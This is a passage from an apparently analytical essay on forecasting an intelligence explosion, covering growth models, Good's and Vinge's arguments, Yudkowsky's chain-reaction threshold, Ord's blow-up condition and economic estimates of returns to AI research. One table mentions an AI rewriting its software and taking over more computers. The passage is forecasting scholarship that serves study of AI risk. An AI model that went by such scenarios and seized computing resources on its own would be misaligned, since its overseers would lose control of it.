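Growth also sped up more gradually than the word "revolution" suggests. On Roodman's figures, GWP grew by about 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820 and by 0.8% a year over the next 50 years. The rate was about 2% before the First World War and nearly 5% in the 1950s and 1960s, and it has averaged about 3.5% since 1970. Christiano thinks that three plain exponentials are a terrible fit to the record since 1500. Hanson avoids this problem with a very slow switch to industry, but that makes his industrial era look much like a long acceleration.

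AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plotted doubling times against GWP as a rough check and found the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend. Like Kurzweil's chart, that graph covers so many powers of ten that it can hide a departure from the trend. Roodman's test is more sensitive.

Hanson reported that his three modes missed the data by an average of 1.7%, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. That comparison is not quite fair to the hyperbola, which has two or three adjustable numbers while the three modes have eight. A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better even if it is wrong.

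Hanson's model also has no simple equation for the economy's jumps from one mode to the next. Roodman said he had never seen one, and was interested in building a random model in which technology advances in episodes. Such a model might explain the nineteenth century better than either existing model. It would probably make the next episode harder to date, because the timing of each jump would also be random.

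### The Industrial Revolution as a rare event

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), the economist Wim Naudé treats the Industrial Revolution as something that might easily never have happened. Naudé applies the hard-steps model, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised in 1983 to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in the Earth's history. In this model, an event requires k unlikely steps, each of which would normally take far longer than the time available. The chance of completing them all by time t is then proportional to t^k. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely, so successes tend to come near the end of the available period.

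Naudé argues that industrial growth needed at least six such steps, including a population large enough to produce many ideas, enough knowledge to make the ideas useful, and a shift by parents towards having fewer, better-educated children. This would explain why humans went about 300,000 years without an industrial revolution and then had only one. Nobody could have predicted its date from earlier growth, because the economy would have looked stagnant until the last step was complete.

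He puts that last step at around 1700. To find the date, he looked for the level of output above which the yearly figures best fit a power law, a pattern in which high values become rarer at a regular rate. But a smooth hyperbola also produces a power law, so the pattern doesn't show that anything special happened in 1700. The date also fits poorly with one of the steps, since English families only started having far fewer children in the late nineteenth century.

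The number six is also an assumption. Carter had proposed six steps for the evolution of intelligent life, and Naudé chose his own steps from theories of economic growth. A single industrial revolution can't show whether it took six unlikely steps, two, or none. That it happened only once is weak evidence anyway, because industry spread so quickly from Britain that other regions had little chance to invent it independently.

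Naudé expects the growth that began in 1700 to end badly. He compares it to a cancer that kills its host, and estimates from physical limits on energy that it must stop in less than 400 years. If people build an artificial superintelligence and it makes growth explode, he puts the limit about 26 years after its invention. This second limit has no calendar date because it depends on when the superintelligence is invented.

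## Good and Vinge: the first machine smarter than people as the trigger

The best-known argument that begins with the invention of a superintelligence is much older than Naudé's. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published it in 1965, when there was no trend in AI progress to extrapolate. He described what would follow the invention of the first machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual task. Vernor Vinge later gave a range of years for that event and claimed that nobody could foresee what would come after it.

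### Good's argument, step by step

The argument takes up one paragraph of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Written out as steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
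4. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

None of these steps includes a growth rate or a year. The argument would be just as strong if computers improved slowly, or if the first such machine arrived in 2900.

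Step 4 is the weak one. The earlier steps show that the machine could design machines better than people can, but not that it could design something better than itself, or that each new machine would improve on the last by as much as before. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, and most of the later dispute is about whether he was right.

Good forecast that the machine would probably arrive by 2000, but this was only his opinion and was not based on a trend. The timing depended on funders as well as on science. He expected people and computers working closely together to achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants. Simulating all of a person's neurons might cost $100 billion, and he doubted that anyone would pay even a small fraction of that before seeing a working machine.

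His guess about the design was much better, though it didn't help him predict when the machine would arrive. He expected a very large artificial neural network with strong language ability, which would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement. That is a fair description of today's leading AI systems.

### Vinge's four routes and his window

Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

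- computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvements to the human brain

Vinge saw the number of possible routes as another reason to expect the event. He suspected that improving people would be easier than building a mind from nothing, and that the internet might reach superhuman intelligence first. But having several routes also makes the trigger harder to spot, because observers don't know which one to watch.

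The first three routes depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge based his date range largely on that trend, writing, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising results within thirty years.

Vinge also described a 1992 workshop at which most participants thought that hardware would match the human brain in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032. His own window is almost the same. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another minority thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the smaller gap closes by 2007 and the larger one around 2042. The window therefore depends on the majority's guess about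 how much computing a neuron does.

Vinge could give a window for the event and still deny that anyone could foresee its aftermath. The date depends on computers and human engineers, who have a long track record, but the aftermath depends on minds that don't exist yet. Vinge compared their arrival to the rise of humans. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected the next step to be as large, and wrote that old models would have to be discarded.

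Hanson thinks Vinge's claim goes too far. He argues that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already study minds very different from their own. He expects the future to get gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has. Vinge's claim is also hard to keep to, since he himself went on to discuss what minds smarter than people might be like.

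Like Kurzweil's date of 2029, the window is based on hardware, so it can't show when the software will be ready. Vinge knew this, and expected intelligent machines to come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, as Kurzweil estimated, the fastest supercomputer matched it around 2011. Vinge's window doesn't close for another four years.

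### A threshold that Fermi could calculate

People might be unable to predict when a trigger will occur because they do not know how capable a machine has to be to set it off, are waiting for a discovery that nobody has made, or cannot agree on the warning signs.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates a threshold with the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The team stacked uranium and graphite bricks in layers, and each layer raised k by giving neutrons more chances to hit an atom before they escaped.

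Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. The team left neutron-absorbing rods in place while adding layer 57, then pulled one out in stages. After each stage the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. The count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, until the team shut the reaction down.

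Someone who had only the graph would have expected it to level off again. Yudkowsky's main objection to predicting the future from curves is that they show what happened under the old conditions, and crossing a threshold changes those conditions. He makes the same point about economic growth and computing. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but never in larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself.

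Physics set the threshold for the chain reaction in Chicago, but the date it was reached depended on a wartime government paying for the uranium and graphite, on how fast the team stacked the bricks, and on when Fermi gave the order. That day he had stopped work for lunch when the reaction was only a few steps away.

Nobody has a figure like "layer 57" for AI. Yudkowsky lists the date of an intelligence explosion among the things people would like to know but probably can't. He hopes instead to learn roughly what k is, where k now stands for the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence. He sketches three possibilities:

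| Value of k | Argument for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | The easy improvements run out quickly | Self-improvement fizzles out |
| Slightly above 1 | Any one AI is small beside the whole economy | Growth speeds up gradually |
| Far above 1 | An AI can rewrite its software and take over more computers without waiting for new chip factories | A very fast explosion |

The speed of growth can be extremely sensitive to the details. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the reaction grew slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If all the neutrons had come out without delay, the same k would have doubled their number every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky warns that uranium isn't intelligent and that he is not arguing by analogy. The example shows how a threshold can work, but it gives no reason to think that AI has one.

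### Discoveries that nobody sees coming

Fermi could calculate his threshold in 1942 because he understood neutrons by then. In 1939 he had been 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) compares this with Wilbur Wright's remark to his brother in 1901, two years before they flew, that powered flight was fifty years away.

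Yudkowsky argues that people who can't see how to do something feel much the same whether the missing idea is two years away or fifty. Outsiders are even less able to judge, because the date depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most forecasters know only what is average for the field.

Two famous mistakes are too few to establish how often experts get the timing wrong, and Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. The Chicago story even counts slightly against him, because once the physics was clear, the people closest to the work could predict the threshold to within one layer of bricks.

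A reader's comment on the essay compares waiting for a discovery to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 after a hundred failures, so a forecaster who keeps answering "20 more" isn't making a mistake, even just before the roll that succeeds. If progress followed a hyperbola, the wait would instead shrink as the limit date approached. The die model could explain why so many people, whenever they were asked, have placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, although guesswork would explain it too.

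### Smoke without an alarm

The essay's title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is. An alarm gets people to leave because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

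He argues that AI will never have such an alarm, because people can always dispute what an achievement means. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but also that a computer could play chess without much general intelligence.

At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not achieve within two years. Most of the panel thought human-level AI was very far off. After a silence, two panelists answered. One said AI would not score 80% or more on Winograd schemas, sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score then was between 50% and 60%, and within months a new method reached 70%. Models reached about 90% in 2019, so the forecast seems to have narrowly held.

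The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the evidence does. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, some estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was an even chance within 44 years. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their answer was 121 years. Readers of the essay pointed out that the second group first had to estimate when several particular jobs would be automated, and may have given a later final date to stay consistent.

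Yudkowsky allows that there may be signs that a machine smarter than people is near, but argues that people won't agree about them until very late. That forecast has held up so far, since technology leaders described the same months of progress in 2026 very differently. But disagreement doesn't prove that every individual forecast is worthless, so his evidence doesn't establish that nobody can know when the machine is coming.

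### Defeaters, wars and failed software

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument in a way that allows for outside events. He used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than anyone, and "AI++" for machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+.

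Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", which are obstacles such as a disaster, a loss of interest in building such machines, or a deliberate effort to prevent them. In *The Singularity*, "before long" might mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades. On that scale a ten-year ban or a war would hardly matter unless it had permanent effects.

The qualification means that a war that ended AI research would count as a defeater, not as evidence against Chalmers's argument. But without an estimate of how likely defeaters are, readers can't tell how likely the conclusion is. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, and complained on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The article does define them, but its definition of AI++ relies on the gap in intelligence between a person and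 a mouse, which nobody can measure.

Vinge thought in 1993 that deliberate attempts to prevent the Singularity would fail. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country banning it only ensures someone else gets it first. His argument assumes that rivals can't make an agreement that binds them all, and he gave no historical cases to support it.

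Vinge took other kinds of failure more seriously. In a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he (2007) imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the software. With no outside shock, large projects collapse, customers stop wanting faster chips that they can't use, and Moore's law ends without reaching a physical barrier. In 2040, elderly enthusiasts wander around asking where the Singularity is.

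Vinge considers wars and disasters in his other scenarios. In one, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War returns and could destroy civilisation. In another, the "Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, which could delay the trigger for centuries without ruling it out. Vinge found these cycles much more plausible than a long peaceful golden age, but he still thought the singularity was the most likely future that avoided catastrophe.

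### Thorstad on diminishing returns

The first machine smarter than people might not trigger an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes step 4 of Good's argument. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

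He argues that research is like fishing in a pond without restocking it, because the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put far more money and people into research while that research became 18 times less productive. Using machines as the researchers wouldn't make the remaining discoveries any easier.

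One reply is that chips kept improving through the 18-fold fall because research effort grew to match it. People take decades to train as researchers, but a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the computers to run the copy. Researchers use equations for self-improvement to try to work out whether effort would then grow faster than the problems get harder.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process became infinitely fast and the rest did not speed up, the whole process would run only ten times faster. This is a strong argument against infinite growth but a much weaker one against dramatic change, because research that ran ten times faster would get through a decade's work in a year.

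His evidence that intelligence lags behind computing power is mixed. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in performance. But chess ratings usually use a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. Linear gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds, though this objection doesn't apply to weather forecasts.

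Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the other side's evidence. Chalmers suggested that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad answers that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, can't show what would happen over many rounds of self-improvement. He also concedes that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His argument is therefore strongest against the enormous rise in intelligence that Chalmers and others describe, and a shorter burst remains possible.

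### One trigger or many small advances

Hanson and Paul Christiano both expect AI to transform the economy, but they doubt that a single machine will set off the change. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this at length in 2008, and Christiano made an argument similar to Hanson's ten years later.

Hanson argues that designers make the easiest improvements first, so a machine that makes itself 1% smarter may find the next 1% harder. Computers have been making chip engineers more productive for decades, but Moore's law didn't speed up. Yudkowsky also attributes to him the argument that one AI would contribute only a tiny part of the world's progress in computer science, just as one person does, though Yudkowsky notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed this description. Hanson does expect a sudden change of pace, as in his growth modes, but it would involve the whole economy.

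Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extraordinarily good at research, somebody will probably have built one that is quite good at it, and companies will already be using it. The trigger would then be a small step in a world that is already changing fast.

Yudkowsky answers with the example of human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence needn't become steadily harder. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also comes from natural selection, and engineers may face different obstacles.

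Yudkowsky and Christiano later looked for a nearer-term question on which they disagreed. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in the same week of July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast had made this result about twice as likely as Christiano's had, which is only weak evidence about their larger disagreement. The close timing fits Christiano's picture of close competition somewhat better than it fits a single machine pulling far ahead of the others.

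### What could be checked in advance

Christiano's view can be tested because he defined a gradual change as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy now grows by about 3%. If output ever jumps from ordinary growth to doubling in a year, he will have been wrong. People would get a few years' notice from this test if he is right, but none if Yudkowsky is.

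Vinge's signs that the singularity would not happen have been easier to check. He wrote in 1993 that if it was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, but performance kept improving. His "Age of Failed Dreams" scenario also looks unlikely now that AI systems solve research problems in mathematics and chip makers can sell all the computing power they produce. This removes some of the reasons the trigger might never come, but doesn't show when it might.

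It would be most useful to measure k itself. In a pile where k is below 1, each neutron from outside leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, counting itself. That is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Physicists can therefore track this total as they add bricks and work out how many bricks would make it infinite. If AI behaves similarly, each improvement that people make will lead to a growing number of further improvements by machines before the process can sustain itself, and a company that tracked that number could see the threshold coming.

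This works only if k rises smoothly. Christiano's argument implies that it will, in which case years of faster progress would precede even a real threshold. But if one discovery lifts k from 0.5 to 1.5, the last measurement before it will look ordinary.

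## AI that speeds up its own development: when the mathematics gives an asymptote

Even if each round of self-improvement leads to more than one further round, the process has a limit date only if the rounds also get shorter fast enough. Suppose AI systems take over the research that makes computer chips faster, and run on the chips they improve. They first double chip speed in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, and chip speed passes every finite level before then. Ord uses this example as a simplified version of a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985.

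Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because factories need time to make the new chips. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would take about three weeks, so the one-month minimum takes effect after 46.5 months, when chips are 32 times as fast as at the start. At month 48, when speed in the original example becomes infinite, these chips have completed six doublings and are 64 times as fast. They continue to double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold a year, but this is exponential growth, so their speed never becomes infinite. Any minimum doubling time, however short, removes the asymptote in the same way.

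### Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled the whole community of computer scientists, both human and artificial. Let c be the size of that community, with the human part counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, R the rate of spending on AI, and A a constant. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Money adds artificial scientists, and a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. Combining the equations gives

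dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the community grows in proportion to its own square, so the growth is hyperbolic.

The equations start when the machines can match the human community, and Solomonoff estimated that date separately. He guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 machines would cost $100 billion. With costs halving every four years, the price would fall to $100 million in 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year, the equations would reach infinity about 11 years later, in 2036. But the machines also needed a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take one to 50 years to develop.

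Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he still predicted growth of at least 100-fold over those 11 years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec found a limit date in a simpler model. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to world knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by a fixed factor, so V = eᵂ. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, V = −1/t, which becomes infinite at time zero. If people and computers both contribute,

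V = 1/(e⁻ᵗ − 1).

This mixed curve would be very hard to recognise in advance. Suppose people working alone would double computer speed every two years. Nine years before the limit date, the mixed curve is only 5% above that trend. Three years before, it is 55% above, and four months before, it is nine times as high.

Moravec thought that V = eᵂ was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised by how often they still gave a limit date. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that dx/dt = xʳ gives one for any exponent above 1. Exponents closer to 1 only postpone the date. If x starts at 1 and time is in years, the limit date is one year away when r is 2, ten years when r is 1.1, and a century when r is 1.01.

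### The blow-up condition

Many recent models of self-improving AI lead to the same kind of equation,

dA/dt = kAʳ,

where A is some measure of AI capability and k is a constant. When A doubles, its percentage growth rate is multiplied by 2ʳ⁻¹. If r is above 1, each doubling is therefore shorter than the last by the same proportion, and the times add up to a finite total, as they do with 2 years, 1 year and 6 months. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, doublings get longer.

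Ord asks what happens if growth follows some other rule, dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity.

If f(A) is always positive and this integral is finite, A has a limit date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The table applies it to five rules:

| f(A) | Length of successive doublings | Limit date? |
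|---|---|---|
| A | constant | no |
| A log A | the nth is roughly proportional to 1/n | no |
| A(log A)² | the nth is roughly proportional to 1/n² | yes |
| A^1.1 | each about 7% shorter than the last | yes |
| A² | each half as long as the last | yes |

When the growth rate is proportional to A log A, each doubling takes less time than the last, so growth is super-exponential. But the doubling times shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series passes every finite number, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every decade grows this way, and has 309 digits after a century.

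Ord suggests that the rule might arise because AI researchers learn a little from one another. If each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, A, total progress is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil put a similar argument to Moravec and Vinge in 2003. By Sandberg's account, Kurzweil thought doubling the number of internet users doubles the number of people the network serves but adds much less to its value for each of them.

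Ord accepts that only a narrow range of rules falls between exponential growth and growth with a limit date. The distinction also matters less in practice than in mathematics, because any real process would hit a physical limit long before reaching a 309-digit number.

### Improvements that arrive in generations

In a smooth equation, feedback is instantaneous, but an AI company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. Sound engineers can ignore the equivalent delay when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, because each loop takes a fraction of a second, but in AI development a loop can take months or years.

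With separate generations, the equation becomes

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the next values in the stepped version are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The smooth version reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each generation takes one unit, the stepped version has only reached 2 by then. It then grows super-exponentially, but A stays finite at every date because each generation adds a finite amount and only finitely many generations fit before any date.

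Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Capability has a limit date if, and only if:

- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the improvements add up to an infinite total

However much each generation improves on the last, there is no limit date unless the generation times add up to a finite total. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability by 2ᴬ. Capability grows extremely fast, but there is no limit date because the times add up to infinity. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, so there is a limit date even if that generation adds only 1/n to capability.

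The theorem also explains why the forecasts of historical milestones, with their steadily shrinking waits, kept a limit date despite moving in separate steps.

Generation times that shrink to zero are mathematically possible, but Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could achieve them. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but designing a better training run takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The faster kinds of improvement cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out unless the slower kinds continued too.

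### The phases of an explosion

If generation times have a floor and each generation improves capability by the same proportion, Ord expects four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Research runs at machine speed and generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
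4. Capability nears a ceiling and levels off, as on a logistic curve.

Acceleration happens only in the second phase, when machines are replacing people. The ceiling in the fourth phase could be well below the limits of intelligence, because chips, training data or the basic design of neural networks might stop the process first.

Someone living through the second phase couldn't tell from the growth figures whether there was a limit date. If capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability grows super-exponentially but never reaches infinity. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached. Ord therefore treats measurements of accelerating returns as limited evidence for an explosion, and thinks AI companies should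 perhaps have to report their generation times as well.

The choice of measure can also create an infinity. If a machine's success rate reaches 100%, its average time between failures becomes infinite. Ord gives a similar warning about the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, not infinite intelligence.

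### The economists' threshold

To find out whether real AI research could produce accelerating growth, economists start with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δLᵏA^(1−β), with k = λ.

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. A has an exponent below 1, so if L is constant, technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

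AI changes this because better technology can supply more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the amount of compute, meaning the computing power available to run it. If AI does all the research, L = CA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If C is fixed, this equation again becomes dA/dt = kAʳ, where r = 1 + λ − β. When λ exceeds β, r is greater than 1, so growth is hyperbolic in the broad sense and has a limit date.

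Thorstad's objection that the easiest discoveries come first is an argument for a large β. In this model, diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are strong enough to outweigh the growth in AI labour.

The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. It can be estimated from history because, when technology grows at a steady rate, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If the ratio is above 1, each doubling of AI labour produces more than enough progress to double AI labour again.

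The date depends on more than the ratio. Suppose λ is 0.5 and efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. The limit date is then less than four years away with returns of 2, 11 years away with returns of 1.2, and 28 years away with returns of 1.07. If automation immediately made research ten times faster, all three waits would be a tenth as long.

### Estimates close to the threshold

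*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates from four groups: Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | several areas of technology | not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
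| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the ranges include values above and below 1, so the evidence doesn't settle whether software could improve itself at an accelerating rate. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the chance at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

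Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong researcher. This implies that enough first-year computer-science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and distinguishes progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

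Growth accelerates only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve quickly, so the slower of the two determines whether it does. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but progress is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure comes from dividing efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by research staff growth of about 2.4-fold a year. The 95% range for that figure is 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli doesn't treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

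Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. One of Tadepalli's sources finds that the compute needed for a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well for small and large models, finds gains of about 9% a year. With the same growth in research staff, the first rate would give returns of 1.36 and the second 0.1.

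An estimate just above 1 differs little in practice from one just below it. With λ again at 0.5, after efficiency had risen a thousandfold, the growth rate would be about 25% higher with returns of 1.07 and about 23% lower with returns of 0.93. In both cases, AI would have improved at a nearly steady exponential rate.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on a single scale. For progress to accelerate without outside help, a one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the current figure at 9%, based on reported productivity gains among AI engineers, and think it has been rising.

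Nine is 60% of 15, so the feedback is about 0.6 times as strong as it needs to be. That is a first, very uncertain measurement of something like Yudkowsky's k. By the formula for Fermi's pile, a k of 0.6 would turn each improvement from outside the loop into about 2.5 improvements in total. The estimate is compatible with Tadepalli's, which concerns whether growth would accelerate as automation advanced, not whether today's feedback is already strong enough.

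### Whether scarce compute would stop the explosion

A million AI researchers might have too few chips to test all their ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists compute for experiments and training data among the limits that may slow software progress. Experiments already use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate suggesting that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

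If research effort is a weighted product of AI labour and compute for experiments, with half the weight on each, then fixing the compute lowers the exponent of A from 1 + λ − β to 1 + λ/2 − β. The returns would then have to exceed 2 instead of 1 for an asymptote, and every central estimate in the table falls short of that. If every researcher needed a fixed amount of compute, extra researchers would eventually contribute nothing and the acceleration would stop.

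A common reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an improved algorithm can train a model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. If the number of experiments the chips can run grows as quickly as AI labour, both parts of the product grow with A and the threshold goes back to 1. But this doesn't work if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments as large as the latest training runs, because the chips limit the number of those however good the algorithms become.

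The evidence doesn't yet show which side is right. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Their results ranged from almost no substitution to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The group suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A much cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers or twice the compute.

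Companies can also buy more compute. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. In 2026, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out how such loops combine. Loops too weak to sustain acceleration individually can sustain it together. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and loops through the economy added another 0.5, the total would pass the threshold of 1. But compute would no longer be fixed, and progress would depend on how quickly the world could make chips.

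### Software, AI-technology and full-stack explosions

Davidson and colleagues distinguish explosions by how much of the supply chain AI has to automate. In a software explosion, AI improves only algorithms, data and other software. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips and methods for making them. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also mine the materials, build the factories and make the chips.

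| Explosion | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | 10¹²-fold |
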